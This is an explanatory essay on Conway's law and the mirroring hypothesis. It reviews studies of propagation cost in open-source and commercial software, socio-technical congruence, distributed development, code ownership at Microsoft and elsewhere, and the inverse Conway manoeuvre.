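Brusoni and Prencipe (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, tried to work out when a company needs an integrator's knowledge. When technology changes slowly and dependencies are predictable, as in a product assembled from standard parts, companies can buy modules from one another. When technology changes fast and dependencies are unpredictable, a single company or a very close group of companies does better. Integrators suit the cases in between, such as carmaking, where technology is fairly stable but noise and vibration depend on subtle links between body, chassis, engine and drive train. If separate suppliers make these parts and nobody understands the links, the assembled car may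 not work.

There is some evidence that firms benefit from understanding the parts they outsource. Fujitsu bought hard-disk components from suppliers, as its competitors did, but continued its own research on the components and the whole drive. When a new type of recording head made the parts much more interdependent, Fujitsu handled the change best. Brusoni and Pavitt (2003), in *Problem solving and the co-ordination of innovative activities*, report on the construction of chemical plants, whose modules are so well understood that owners can hand the whole design to a contractor. Projects where owners did this from the start, with almost no input of their own, performed worst on cost and time. Projects where the owner's and the contractor's engineers designed the plant together performed best. Owners chose their own arrangements, so some of the difference may be due to the kinds of plant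 or owner involved.

Brusoni and colleagues linked the change in how aircraft engine makers worked with suppliers to the arrival of digital controls in the early 1980s. Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital Aircraft Engine Control System*, points out that electronic controls were introduced gradually during the years Brusoni and colleagues classify as hydromechanical. This makes it harder to attribute the new arrangements to a sudden change in technology, but it doesn't undermine the claim that engine makers need to understand what they buy.

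I'd be more cautious about how well partial mirroring works in general. Colfer and Baldwin suggest that all the partially mirrored firms in their review performed well because scholars like to study successful firms. Nobody knows how many companies acquired the extra knowledge and failed anyway. Leo (2019), in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, argues on theoretical grounds that standard interfaces let a company loosen its organisation only if it also knows enough about how the components interact. He advises managers to keep a more integrated organisation when their industry is innovating heavily or their customers demand high performance.

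Partial mirroring also uses up some of the attention that mirroring is meant to save. If one of the furniture shop's payments programmers spends a day a week learning the website and warehouse programs, the shop loses a fifth of that person's programming time. In return, somebody might notice that a customer who swaps an armchair for a sofa needs all three programs to act together.

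## Do products resemble the organisations that make them?

We can't tell from Conway's two compilers whether the organisation or the task shaped the product. Testing this would require different organisations to build the same thing.

Software comes close to providing this experiment. Volunteers write much of the open-source software in use. They often live in different countries, work for different employers and never meet, and nobody can give them orders. Companies have built software for the same purposes with full-time staff who share an employer and usually a building. In *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012) compared products from both kinds of organisation, predicting that the volunteers' code would be more modular.

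### How far a change can travel

MacCormack and colleagues measured modularity by *propagation cost*, the average share of a system's files that a change to one file could affect, directly or through other files. They counted a dependency wherever code in one file calls a function (a named set of instructions) in another. A program can find all these calls automatically, but it can't find all the dependencies between the parts of an aircraft engine this way.

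Their example is a system of six elements, A to F. A depends on B and C, B depends on D, C depends on E, and E depends on F. If F changes, E may have to change, and then C, and then A.

| Element that changes | Elements the change could reach | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 |
| B | A, B | 2 |
| C | A, C | 2 |
| D | A, B, D | 3 |
| E | A, C, E | 3 |
| F | A, C, E, F | 4 |

Six elements give 36 possible pairs, counting each element with itself. Changes can travel along 15 of them, so the propagation cost is 15/36, or 41.7 per cent.

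For thousands of files, matrix multiplication gives the same count. Let M be a table with a 1 wherever the row's file directly depends on the column's file. The filled cells of M² show dependencies that run through one intermediate file, those of M³ show dependencies through two, and so on. In the example, M has five filled cells, M² has three, M³ has one and M⁴ has none. Adding the six cells that link each element to itself gives 15.

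Propagation cost depends on how dependencies are arranged as well as how many there are. If F also depended on A, the system would have six direct dependencies instead of five, but A, C, E and F would form a loop, so a change to any of them could reach the other three. The number of filled cells would rise from 15 to 27, and the propagation cost from 41.7 to 75 per cent.

### One product, two kinds of organisation

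MacCormack and colleagues looked for open-source products with many users and at least 300 source files, and paired each with a product of the same type, and where possible of similar size, from a close-knit organisation. They found pairs for five types of product. For operating systems they made two comparisons, because Solaris, the better-known match for Linux, has nearly twice as many files.

| Product type | Open-source community | Propagation cost | Close-knit organisation | Propagation cost |
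|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial management | GnuCash | 7.74% | MyBooks | 47.14% |
| Word processing | AbiWord | 8.25% | StarWriter | 41.77% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 23.62% | StarCalc | 54.31% |
| Operating system | Linux | 7.18% | Solaris | 22.59% |
| Operating system, similar size | Linux | 7.21% | XNU | 24.83% |
| Database | MySQL | 11.30% | Berkeley DB | 43.23% |

GnuCash, which is open source, and MyBooks are almost the same size, with 466 and 471 files. A change to an average file could reach about 36 files in GnuCash and 222 in MyBooks. The share of files that such a change could reach is called the propagation cost, and in every pair it is lower for the open-source product, by a factor of two to six. MacCormack and colleagues put the largest difference at a factor of eight, but no pair in their results differs by that much.

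The number of direct dependencies explains little of this. In the spreadsheet pair, the open-source product has proportionally more direct dependencies than its commercial counterpart but less than half the propagation cost. MacCormack and colleagues say that the managers they work with almost always believe their designs are highly modular. Whiteboard diagrams don't show the chains of calls between files.

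Gnumeric has by far the highest propagation cost of the open-source products, so the researchers checked who had written it. One person had made almost 40 per cent of the changes, and the top four had made about 70 per cent. In the Apache web server, which is also open source but has a propagation cost below 1 per cent, the most active person had made less than 7 per cent of the changes and the top four less than 25 per cent. Gnumeric was open source, but something close to a small team wrote it, and its code resembled a small team's code. This supports the hypothesis, but the researchers looked for an explanation only after seeing an odd result, and they did not examine the other products' contributors in the same detail.

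### What else could explain the gap

If each product in a pair were equally likely to be the more modular one, the probability that the open-source product would be more modular in all five pairs is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but StarWriter and StarCalc were part of the same German company's office suite. Five pairs is also a very small sample. MacCormack and colleagues tested the individual files within each pair too, and found highly significant differences. But those tests only show that two bodies of code differ, and the organisation is just one of many possible reasons.

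Companies rarely let researchers see their code, so the study used substitutes for most of the commercial products. StarWriter, StarCalc, Solaris and XNU began inside companies that later published the code, and the researchers studied the published versions. They classed Berkeley DB as the work of a close-knit team, although it always had an open-source licence, because a handful of developers wrote it, working closely together. They classed MySQL as a community project, although a Swedish company sponsored it, because its 60 developers lived in 25 countries and most worked from home. These choices are reasonable, since the hypothesis is about the ties between developers, not how their software is licensed. But the researchers had no detailed records of the commercial teams, and some of the organisations weren't small. The company behind StarWriter had 150 to 200 employees.

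The products also differ in age, and people who build a type of product later can learn from earlier attempts. The version of MyBooks compared dates from the early 1990s, while the GnuCash project started in 1997. The comparison of Linux and Solaris is the best evidence against this objection. Both appeared at about the same time and drew on the older operating system Unix, but Linux had less than a third of the propagation cost of Solaris.

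A more serious problem is that modular code may attract volunteers. Suppose a hundred people each publish a program, some modular and some tangled, and the way they organise their work has no effect on the code. Volunteers can contribute to a modular program after reading a small part of it, so the modular programs gain contributors and grow. A researcher who later picks only large, popular projects will find that nearly all of them are modular. MacCormack and colleagues raise this possibility and think it helps to explain their results. They also suggest that tangled code may be why the number of people working on Gnumeric fell from more than 50 to between 10 and 15 a year.

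Designers may also make their code modular on purpose. Colfer and Baldwin describe how Netscape opened the code of the Mozilla web browser to outside developers, who rejected it as too complex. A team at Netscape then redesigned the code to do the same things in a more modular way. The team wanted to attract a community, and outsiders had not yet done much work on the code. A close-knit team can evidently build modular software when it has a reason to, but companies that care mostly about speed and features may seldom have one.

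Under all these explanations, the type of organisation is still linked to the type of product, but there is less reason to think that communication limits caused the link. MacCormack and colleagues think several mechanisms work at once, with the founder's design mattering most at first and the organisation mattering more as others add code. Twenty years after Linus Torvalds released the first version of Linux, other people had written 95 per cent of the code.

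The study also left out open-source projects with only one or two developers, which are very common, because such projects aren't loose organisations. That makes sense for the comparison, but it excludes the people who can talk to each other most easily. If the hypothesis is right, a pair of volunteers should write code about as tangled as a company team's. The study has no data to test this, and none on programs written by one person.

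The study also tests something weaker than Conway's claim that the parts of a system correspond to the groups that designed it. MacCormack and colleagues didn't record which contributor wrote which file, so their results show only that loosely connected people produced loosely connected code. An open-source program could have a low propagation cost even if every contributor worked on every part of it.

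### What 142 studies found

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed a much wider range of studies. In 2009, they searched 19 journals and a computing database for terms such as "modularity" and "division of labor". They removed studies that looked at only the technical or only the organisational side, followed up references, and kept 103. A second search in 2015 added 39. The largest groups are software, with 39 studies, cars, with 19, and semiconductors, with 15.

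Sixty-eight of the 142 studies asked how common mirroring is, and Colfer and Baldwin classified each as showing strong, partial or no mirroring.

| Studies of how common mirroring is | Strong | Partial | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in whole industries | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Within firms | 12 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 13 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| Management of knowledge | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
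| Alliances between firms | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| **All industries and firms** | **35 (70%)** | **11 (22%)** | **4 (8%)** | **50** |
| **Open collaborative projects** | **5 (28%)** | **3 (17%)** | **10 (56%)** | **18** |

Even within firms, a quarter of the studies found only partial mirroring or none. Three of the four unsupportive studies of firms concern software. These are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that the weak results for open collaborative projects, most of which write software, may be partly due to the kind of product and not just the lack of an employer.

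The percentages are shares of published studies, not of companies, and each study counts equally whether it covers one project or a whole industry. The seven studies of industries all describe a new, more modular design that led an industry to break up, and scholars are less likely to write the history of an industry where nothing changed. Colfer and Baldwin also acknowledge that their coding was subjective.

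The other 74 studies examined how well mirrored organisations perform, and their results are more divided. Of the 64 that concern firms, 21 found that mirrored organisations did well and 10 that unmirrored ones did poorly, both of which support mirroring. But 13 found that unmirrored organisations did well, 6 that mirrored ones did poorly, and 20 that partly mirrored ones did well. A few studies fall into more than one group. Across all 74, successes outnumber failures by three to one, probably because scholars prefer to study successful firms.

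### Working on the same code without talking

Of the ten unsupportive studies of open projects, Colfer and Baldwin consider one flawed. In four, the core developers worked on many modules at once instead of keeping to their own.

The remaining five describe people who gather briefly around a problem and then disperse. Developers of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, sometimes changed the same module on the same day from different parts of the world. In some programming contests, competitors could see, copy and improve each other's entries, and the winning program contained the work of dozens of people. Colfer and Baldwin write that such groups are less a contradiction of mirroring than a sign of how easily people can now form temporary ties. If they had counted these five as mirrored, ten of the 18 studies would support the hypothesis and five would not. Much of the open-source exception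 therefore depends on whether an exchange of messages over a few days counts as a tie.

Contributors can also coordinate some of their work without exchanging messages. Suppose the furniture shop published its code, and a customer abroad wanted invoices in another currency. The customer could read the invoicing program, change a copy, run it to see whether it still worked, and submit the new version. If automatic tests showed that the change stopped the warehouse from reading invoices, the customer could correct it. If the fault only appeared later, somebody could find the change in the project's history and restore the previous version. The next contributor would start from the improved program without having met the customer.

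Coordinating through changes to a shared object is called stigmergy, and social insects do it too. Colfer and Baldwin also mention chess, in which the players don't need to talk because they can both see the board. Code can coordinate contributors in the same way if they can see all of it, change it and quickly see the results. A steel component is harder to coordinate through, because making and testing a new version takes longer.

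Stigmergy needs modular code. If a change to the invoices could affect half of the shop's files, the customer would have to understand half of the system or ask somebody who did. Most programs have a central group of tightly connected files, according to research that Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak published in 2014, but the group tends to be smaller in open-source programs than in comparable commercial ones. A few core contributors usually look after the complicated parts and talk to each other often, while many occasional contributors make small changes elsewhere. Colfer and Baldwin found no study that tested whether the core contributors work mainly on the central files.

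This also helps reconcile the matched products with the review. Four of the five supportive studies of open projects found that the code was modular, and MacCormack or Baldwin led three of them. Most of the unsupportive studies looked at who worked on which part. Both findings can be right if open-source code tends to be modular but the people who write it don't divide themselves along the same lines. Modular code fits the mirroring hypothesis as MacCormack and colleagues tested it, but the lack of matching groups among contributors goes against Conway's claim that the parts of a system copy the groups behind it.

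### Tests since 2019

Gustafsson and Saltan (2019) noted that attempts to verify Conway's law had given mixed results, and questioned whether an open community is a software development organisation. Syeed and Hammouda's earlier study of FreeBSD, *Socio-technical Congruence in OSS Projects*, supported the law but covered only one project. Later researchers have mostly used larger samples of open-source projects, whose records are public.

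A newer test, *Breaking Mirror for the Customers* (Leo, 2022), surveyed 173 companies that assemble computer systems based on Intel's x86 standard, which most personal computers have long used. These companies share one modular architecture and can buy nearly every component ready-made. If they mirrored that architecture, we would expect them all to buy components and leave the design to suppliers. Leo found that companies were more likely to depart from ready-made components if their customers wanted high performance or would lose a lot of money when a system failed. Such companies have to fine-tune the components to work together, which requires knowing how each component works internally.

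The result shows that the same architecture can go with different organisations. But Leo surveyed the firms only once, and measured where the components came from rather than who talked to whom, so the result is weaker evidence about communication than about the boundaries of firms.

Microservices offer a more direct test of whether people keep to their own modules. A microservice is a small, single-purpose program that its developers can release without releasing the rest of the system. Practitioners who cite Conway's law often recommend that each microservice should belong to one team. In *One Microservice per Developer*, Amoroso d'Aragona, Li and colleagues (2023) checked which developers had changed each of 379 microservices in 38 open-source projects.

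Only two of the 38 projects always kept developers to one service. In 16 projects, one person had changed every service, and in another 10, several people had. One contributor to eShopOnContainers had worked on all 17 of its services. Moving permanently from one service to another wouldn't break the rule, and in about half of the projects the typical developer never returned to an earlier service. But most projects also had some developers who went back and forth between services.

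These results are compatible with Conway's law, since Conway allowed one group to design several modules. They show that developers can divide a system into many small programs without dividing themselves in the same way. Amoroso d'Aragona and colleagues suggest that volunteers choose tasks rather than services, and that some projects may split their systems to handle more users. They also quote Mariusz Kamola, who argued in 2019 that open-source teams do follow Conway's law because they form around tasks that concern particular modules. Both could be right over different periods, since a few people might gather around one module for a week, as Kamola's argument implies, and still work on every module within a year.

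The study treats each developer as a stand-in for a team, and none of its projects had staff assigned by a company. It therefore provides little evidence about firms that use microservices to let hundreds of employees work independently. *Toward Organizational Decoupling in Microservices Through Key Developer Allocation* (2025) continues this line of work. It looks for the key developers in microservice projects and studies how they link the teams behind different services.

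Ashraf, Mayr-Dorn and colleagues (2021) studied ten open-source projects in *Do Communities in Developer Interaction Networks align with Subsystem Developer Teams?* They found that groups of developers who interacted with each other mostly matched the software's modules poorly, though the match varied a good deal. To find these groups, they split each project's history into four-month periods, linked developers who had worked on or commented on the same reported problem, and used an algorithm to pick out sets of people with many links to each other. The projects had between 11 and 27 modules but never more than eight such groups at a time. People who worked on a module also had many links to people who didn't.

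Ashraf and colleagues suspect that these wider links help projects survive when people leave. In Flume, one of the ten projects, between 9 and 51 people left from one period to the next, and never more than 27 stayed. If only the people working on a module had known about it, the project could easily have lost that knowledge. Ashraf and colleagues did not test this explanation. They expect a closer match in companies, where managers assign people to teams.

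Other researchers have looked at pairs of people instead of groups. They study *socio-technical congruence*, the share of required coordination that actually takes place. In *On the Fulfillment of Coordination Requirements in Open-Source Software Projects*, Hunsen, Siegmund and Apel studied ten large projects with about 600,000 recorded changes and 2.6 million e-mails. They assumed that two developers needed to coordinate if, within three months, they had changed the same piece of code or two pieces that tend to change together. They counted the need as met if both had written in the same e-mail thread during that time.

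On average, developers met 48 per cent of these needs when they had changed the same piece of code and 50 per cent when they had changed linked pieces. When the researchers shuffled the connections at random, the figures were 41 and 44 per cent, so developers wrote to the people whose work affected theirs more often than chance would predict, but only by six or seven percentage points. For changes to individual functions, the share varied widely between projects, from 18 per cent in BusyBox, a collection of small system tools, to 80 per cent in the database PostgreSQL.

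The high random baseline makes sense because a few very active people wrote much of the code and many of the e-mails. Two such people are likely to have shared a thread whether or not their code was connected. Hunsen and colleagues studied only the mailing lists, so they may have missed conversations in chat rooms or in person. But all ten projects required developers to send their changes to the list for review, so some of the contact on the lists came from this rule rather than from anyone noticing a dependency.

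In *In Search of Socio-Technical Congruence* (2021), Mauerer, Joblin and colleagues applied a similar method to 25 open-source projects, but included comments on reported problems as well as e-mails. They too found patterns of contact and dependency that were very unlikely to arise by chance. But the number of developer pairs who had worked on linked files without any recorded contact wasn't random either, so non-random patterns alone don't show that software mirrors communication. The degree of match between contact and dependency had no measurable relation to the number of bugs.

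## What happens when people do not talk across the dependencies in their code?

Studies inside companies, unlike Mauerer and colleagues' study of open-source projects, have often linked poor coordination to late and faulty work. Large companies keep detailed records of who changed which file, how long each change took and what failed after release. Researchers can therefore compare parts of a single project where everyone has the same employer and deadlines.

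These results are correlations. Nobody has randomly prevented some programmers on a working project from talking to the colleagues whose code affects theirs. Researchers can adjust for other differences between changes, such as size, but only for those they have measured. Difficult changes tend to need more people, take longer and cause more bugs, so delays and bugs could be more common where coordination was poor even if talking made no difference.

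### Who needs to talk to whom

To count missing conversations, researchers need a list of the conversations that should have happened. Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues (2006) developed a way to compute this list from a project's records by multiplying tables that show who works on what and what depends on what.

Suppose Dana, from the furniture shop's website team, changes the checkout page. Emil, from payments, changes the refunds file, and also the stock list because a refunded armchair goes back on sale. Farah, from the warehouse team, also changes the stock list. The task assignment table, TA, records who changes what.

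| TA: who changed what | Checkout | Refunds | Stock list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Emil** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Farah** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each cell in the task dependency table, TD, counts the earlier changes that touched both of two files. A cell on the diagonal counts all the earlier changes that touched a single file.

| TD: files changed together | Checkout | Refunds | Stock list |
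|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkout** | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| **Refunds** | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **Stock list** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The coordination requirements are CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ, where TAᵀ is TA with its rows and columns swapped. TA × TD shows how strongly each person's work is tied to each file: 6, 4 and 0 for Dana; 4, 5 and 3 for Emil; and 0, 0 and 3 for Farah. Multiplying by TAᵀ then adds up each person's numbers for the files that a given colleague changed. For Dana and Emil this gives 6 × 0 + 4 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 4.

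| CR: who needs to coordinate | Dana | Emil | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| **Emil** | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| **Farah** | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Dana and Emil changed different files, but they need to coordinate because the checkout page and refunds often change together. Emil and Farah need to coordinate because they both changed the stock list, but Dana and Farah have no reason to.

Two pairs therefore need to coordinate, and congruence is the share of those pairs that do. If Dana and Emil discuss their changes but Emil and Farah don't, congruence is 50 per cent. It stays at 50 per cent even if Dana and Farah have lunch together every day, because the formula ignores contact that no dependency requires. When one developer works alone, there are no pairs to count.

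The formula is also crude because it treats the need between Dana and Emil, which scored 4, the same as the need between Emil and Farah, which scored 3. According to *Individualized Socio-Technical Congruence*, the original version did not account for how often people communicated or how much they needed to. Later researchers proposed weighted versions.

The result also depends on what counts as a dependency. Cataldo, Herbsleb and Carley (2008) found that files that had changed together in the past predicted who needed to coordinate much better than function calls (the basis of propagation cost) or shared data did. Two files can need to change together for reasons that aren't in the code, such as a new tax rule that affects both the price on the checkout page and the amount of a refund.

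### Slower changes and more failures

In *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013) applied the formula to two commercial projects. The records from the first cover 39 months of work on a data storage product by 114 developers in eight teams at three North American sites. Those from the second cover 65 months of work on car software by 380 developers in 37 teams at eight sites in Europe and India. The companies organised work into modification requests, each for a repair, an improvement or a new feature. The researchers had 8,257 finished requests from the storage project and 4,170 from the car project.

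For both projects, they measured contact by checking whether two developers belonged to the same team and whether the two worked at the same site. These measures show only the opportunity to talk. For the storage project, they could also see whether two people had both commented on a request or discussed it in the company's chat channels.

Requests with higher congruence took less time in both projects, by every available measure of congruence. This held after Cataldo and Herbsleb adjusted for the size of the change, the developers' experience, the teams' workload and whether the people involved worked at several sites. Each measure had a fairly small effect, but together they were the second most important factor in shorter times in the storage project and the third in the car project, behind various kinds of experience. They give the effects in standard deviations, so we can't tell how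 many days a conversation saves. Their results on time for the storage project repeat those of the 2008 paper, so only the car project is a new test.

They also measured failures by checking whether developers had changed a file to repair a defect found after release. Serious defects rarely reached customers in the car project, so there they counted defects found during final testing. In the storage project, an increase in same-team congruence from the lowest observed level (16 per cent) to the highest (42 per cent) was associated with an 18.6 per cent reduction in a file's estimated probability of failure. In the car project, the reduction was only 7.6 per cent, although congruence ranged much more widely, from 1 to 89 per cent.

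Coordination seems to help, but the arrangement of the dependencies was a better predictor of which files would fail. One measure of that arrangement is clustering, which is high when the files linked to a given file are also linked to each other. In the storage project, a file's estimated probability of failure fell from 88 per cent at the lowest level of clustering to 25 per cent at the highest. In the car project, the equivalent reduction was 90 per cent.

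Cataldo and Herbsleb then followed the coordination requirements from month to month. A typical engineer needed to coordinate with about 27 people in the storage project and 26 in the car project. On average, about three of these people were new each month in the storage project and five in the car project, and in some months more than 30 per cent were new. Some of the new ones were people on other teams with whom the engineer had shared no dependency for at least three months.

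The teams stayed much the same while the dependencies changed, and same-team congruence fell considerably over time in both projects. A company whose teams match its software at first may therefore find a few years later that they no longer do. Cataldo and Herbsleb link this to modular design, since earlier research found that teams responsible for separate modules tend to overestimate their independence. The decline is also a good argument for Conway's advice to keep design organisations flexible.

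In the storage project, the 18 people who made half of all the changes found other ways to keep up. Their work crossed team boundaries more than other people's did, and over time they became good at reaching the right colleagues through chat and comments on requests, which the other developers never did. Cataldo and Herbsleb conclude that strong performance has a substantial social component. But knowing the whole system well may explain both why a developer works quickly and why they know whom to ask.

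The study also had no data on e-mails or phone calls, and interviews showed that the storage developers settled design questions in meetings and conference calls. Some pairs who appear not to have talked probably did.

The evidence is weaker for builds. A build combines everybody's latest changes into a working program and fails if the pieces don't fit, so it is an obvious place to look for the effects of poor coordination. Kwan, Schröter and Damian (2011) tested whether builds succeed more often when congruence is higher, and found that in some cases they succeed less often. Kwan wrote in a thesis the same year, *The study of socio-technical coordination using a socio-technical congruence model*, that a team cannot perform well unless its members communicate and stay aware of each other's work. The build results suggest that this claim is too strong. They may also reflect a problem that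 affects all these studies, which is that people talk more when they know something is going wrong.

### Does distance matter?

Integration was the hardest part of the project Herbsleb and Grinter studied at Lucent, a telephone equipment maker with sites in Britain and Germany. Developers at different sites never ran into each other in a corridor. They often didn't know whom to contact at the other site, found it hard to start a conversation with a stranger, and misread each other's behaviour, which damaged trust. Relations improved after engineers from one site spent an extended period at the other.

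Their study describes how distance gets in the way but doesn't measure the delay. Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) measured it in two other Lucent departments, where a modification request took an average of 5 days when people at one site handled it and 12.7 days when several sites were involved. The difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of people, the size and severity of the change, and how widely it was spread across the code. Large changes that affect many modules take longer and are also more likely to involve several sites.

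Distance may still cause delay by increasing the number of people a change needs. Suppose a change to the furniture shop's invoices needs two people when they sit in the same room, but four when the work is split between two cities, because each city needs somebody who understands invoices and somebody who understands the warehouse. An analysis that compares only changes made by equal numbers of people would miss any delay caused by the two extra people. Herbsleb and Mockus concluded that distributing work causes delay indirectly, through things such as larger teams.

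The same pattern appeared in failures at Microsoft. Several thousand developers in 59 buildings in Asia, Europe and North America wrote the operating system Windows Vista. It had more than 3,000 binaries, which are files of machine code such as programs and shared libraries. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird and colleagues (2009) counted each binary's failures in the six months after release and classified the binaries by how far apart their developers worked. For example, a binary belonged to a building if at least 75 per cent of the changes to it came from there.

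In one version of the comparison, binaries with widely distributed developers had 9.2 per cent more failures than the others, but the difference became negligible once the researchers adjusted for the number of developers. Distance alone explained 2 per cent of the variation in failures, and distance and the number of developers together explained 33 per cent. The effect didn't grow steadily with distance. Binaries whose developers worked on the same campus but used different cafeterias had 16 per cent more failures than those from a single building, while the increase for binaries written on several continents was quite low. After adjustment for team size, the largest significant increase was 6 per cent, which would raise a binary's failures from 4 to 4.24.

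Microsoft may have been unusually good at working across distance. Experienced employees, many of them originally from India, moved from its headquarters in Redmond to the Indian site early in the project. The sites held daily calls and took turns staying late or starting early for them. Engineers in different countries often had the same direct manager, and on average a single engineer made 49 per cent of the changes to a binary. The researchers believe these practices helped but did not test whether they did. This is consistent with Conway's law, because these people communicated a great deal.

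Binaries developed in several places might also have been easier to develop, which would hide problems caused by distance. The researchers compared the code's size, complexity, dependencies and testing, and found hardly any difference between these binaries and those developed in one place. The study covers one company that ran its own sites, so it provides little evidence about work outsourced to another company.

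### The organisation chart as a predictor of failure

Distance on the organisation chart mattered more. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) studied 3,404 Vista binaries containing more than 50 million lines of code. They devised eight measures of who had worked on a binary and where those people sat in Microsoft's hierarchy. They illustrated the measures with an invented company of 100 people, in which three large organisations report to the head and 32 engineers have made 250 edits to one binary.

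| Measure | Value in the example | They expected more failures if it was |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who edited the binary and still work at the company | 32 | Higher |
| Engineers who edited it and have left | 0 | Higher |
| Number of edits | 250 | Higher |
| Level of the manager whose staff made more than 75% of the edits (the "owner") | 2 levels below the heads of the organisations | Closer to the top |
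| Share of the owner's organisation that reports to the owner | 7 of 30 | Higher |
| Share of edits from the owner's organisation | 200 of 250 | Lower |
| Share of the binary's engineers who report to the owner | 5 of 32 | Lower |
| Organisations that made more than 10% of the edits | 2 | Higher |

They used the measures to predict which binaries would be failure-prone after release, and compared the predictions with those from five sets of more traditional measures. Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone. Recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged.

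| Basis for the prediction | Number of measures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 8 | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of code changed | 3 | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 19 | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies | 5 | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code covered by tests | 2 | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 1 | 73.8% | 62.9% |

The organisational measures were best on both counts. To check that the model worked on binaries it had not seen, the researchers fitted it to a random two-thirds of the binaries and tested it on the rest. Over 50 repetitions, precision averaged 87 per cent and recall 84 per cent.

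The number of edits appears in both the organisational model and the code-change model, which makes them harder to compare. Some of the organisational model's accuracy may come from how often Microsoft changed each binary. The number of engineers may also partly reflect how large or important a binary is. None of the eight measures records conversations, so the study shows that the spread of a binary's engineers across the company predicts failure, but not that those engineers had failed to talk.

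The study also found that few engineers stayed with the same code. Binaries from earlier versions of Windows had an average of 31 engineers each during Vista's development, and only two of those engineers had changed the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the previous release. Lost knowledge, as well as poor communication between organisations, could therefore explain some of the failures.

*Putting it All Together* (2009) came closer to Conway's two drawings by combining a network of dependencies between components with a network of who had contributed to each one. Its model predicted failures in Vista and in Eclipse, an open-source programming environment, with precision and recall as high as 85 per cent. The model matched or beat earlier methods in every comparison.

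### Many occasional contributors

How the work on a component is divided among its developers may also matter. Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied this in Windows Vista and Windows 7 in *Don't Touch My Code!*. They called developers minor contributors to a binary if they had made less than 5 per cent of the changes to it. Binaries with many minor contributors had more failures both before and after release. The share of changes made by the most active contributor was also related to failures.

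The number of minor contributors helped explain failures even after the researchers accounted for the code's size and complexity. This may be because occasional contributors don't know the code well and don't know whom to ask. But minor contributors may also be more common in code that already has problems, for instance because people across the company need to make small changes to a binary that many others depend on.

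Other researchers got mixed results when they repeated the study on different software. In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc examined seven open-source systems written in Java. In three of them, the number of minor contributors to a package (a group of related files) had a correlation above 0.5 with the number of faults. Large packages have more contributors and more faults, and after adjustment for size the correlation was below 0.5 in all seven systems and statistically significant in only three. Package size generally predicted faults better than any measure of ownership.

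The link was even weaker for individual files. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, objected that the 5 per cent threshold makes little sense for files, which have far fewer contributors than a Windows binary. In a file with ten changes, a single change is 10 per cent of the total, so no one can count as a minor contributor. This is a good objection to the results for files, but it doesn't explain why the link was weak for packages.

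Greiler and colleagues set the threshold at 50 per cent and studied Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They confirmed that ownership is related to quality at Microsoft. Their model identified files with at least one bug with a median precision of 74 per cent and a recall of 38 per cent, so it missed more than half of the faulty files. For directories, the figures were 76 and 60 per cent. They didn't count bug repairs as contributions, since a faulty file that took many people to repair would otherwise have seemed faulty because it had many contributors. The results were very similar when they included repairs. But they counted contributors and bugs over the same release cycle, so the study can't show which came first.

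Differences in how projects work may explain some of the disagreement. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010), which came before the 2011 study, compared Vista with Eclipse and Firefox. Ownership was related to faults in all three, but how strongly depended on the development process. In an open-source project, for example, an experienced developer may review a newcomer's change before it is accepted. Counting changes also misses people who review a lot of a component's code but write little of it.

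A newer replication, *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024), found no strong link between minor contributors and bugs in nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that makes secure messaging software for doctors and dentists. The total number of developers who had changed a file had no strong link to bugs either, but the number of major contributors did, contrary to earlier research. The researchers also reviewed 79 papers on ownership. Only three had published both their code and their data, so other researchers can seldom check whether conflicting results come from differences between projects or from how researchers counted.

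Only 52 developers had ever worked on Brightsquid's projects, compared with several thousand on Vista. In a company that small, an occasional contributor probably knows who wrote the rest of the file and can ask them about it. That would fit the idea that minor contributors cause trouble at Microsoft because they don't know the code's main authors, but Koana and colleagues did not measure who talked to whom.

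## Can a company choose its architecture by rearranging its teams?

Some managers treat Conway's law as a tool. To get a particular architecture, a company could arrange its teams to match it before they write the software. This is the *inverse* (or *reverse*) *Conway manoeuvre*. Conway came close to it in 1968, when he advised managers to organise a design effort according to its need for communication.

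Jonny LeRoy and Matt Simons of the software consultancy Thoughtworks coined the name in *Cutter IT Journal* in December 2010, according to an online entry on Conway's law by their colleague Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software design. They were writing about ageing systems, and in a passage that de Pauw quotes, they argued that dysfunctional organisations tend to create dysfunctional applications, and that a company may want to "begin by breaking down silos" that keep people from working together.

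Thoughtworks then promoted the idea in its regular review of technologies and techniques. Its entry *Inverse Conway Maneuver* (2014) recommended "evolving your team and organizational structure to promote your desired architecture" and added that the technical architecture should ideally be isomorphic to the business architecture. Yourdon and Constantine had used "isomorphic" in 1979 to describe what happens anyway, whereas Thoughtworks used it for what companies should aim at.

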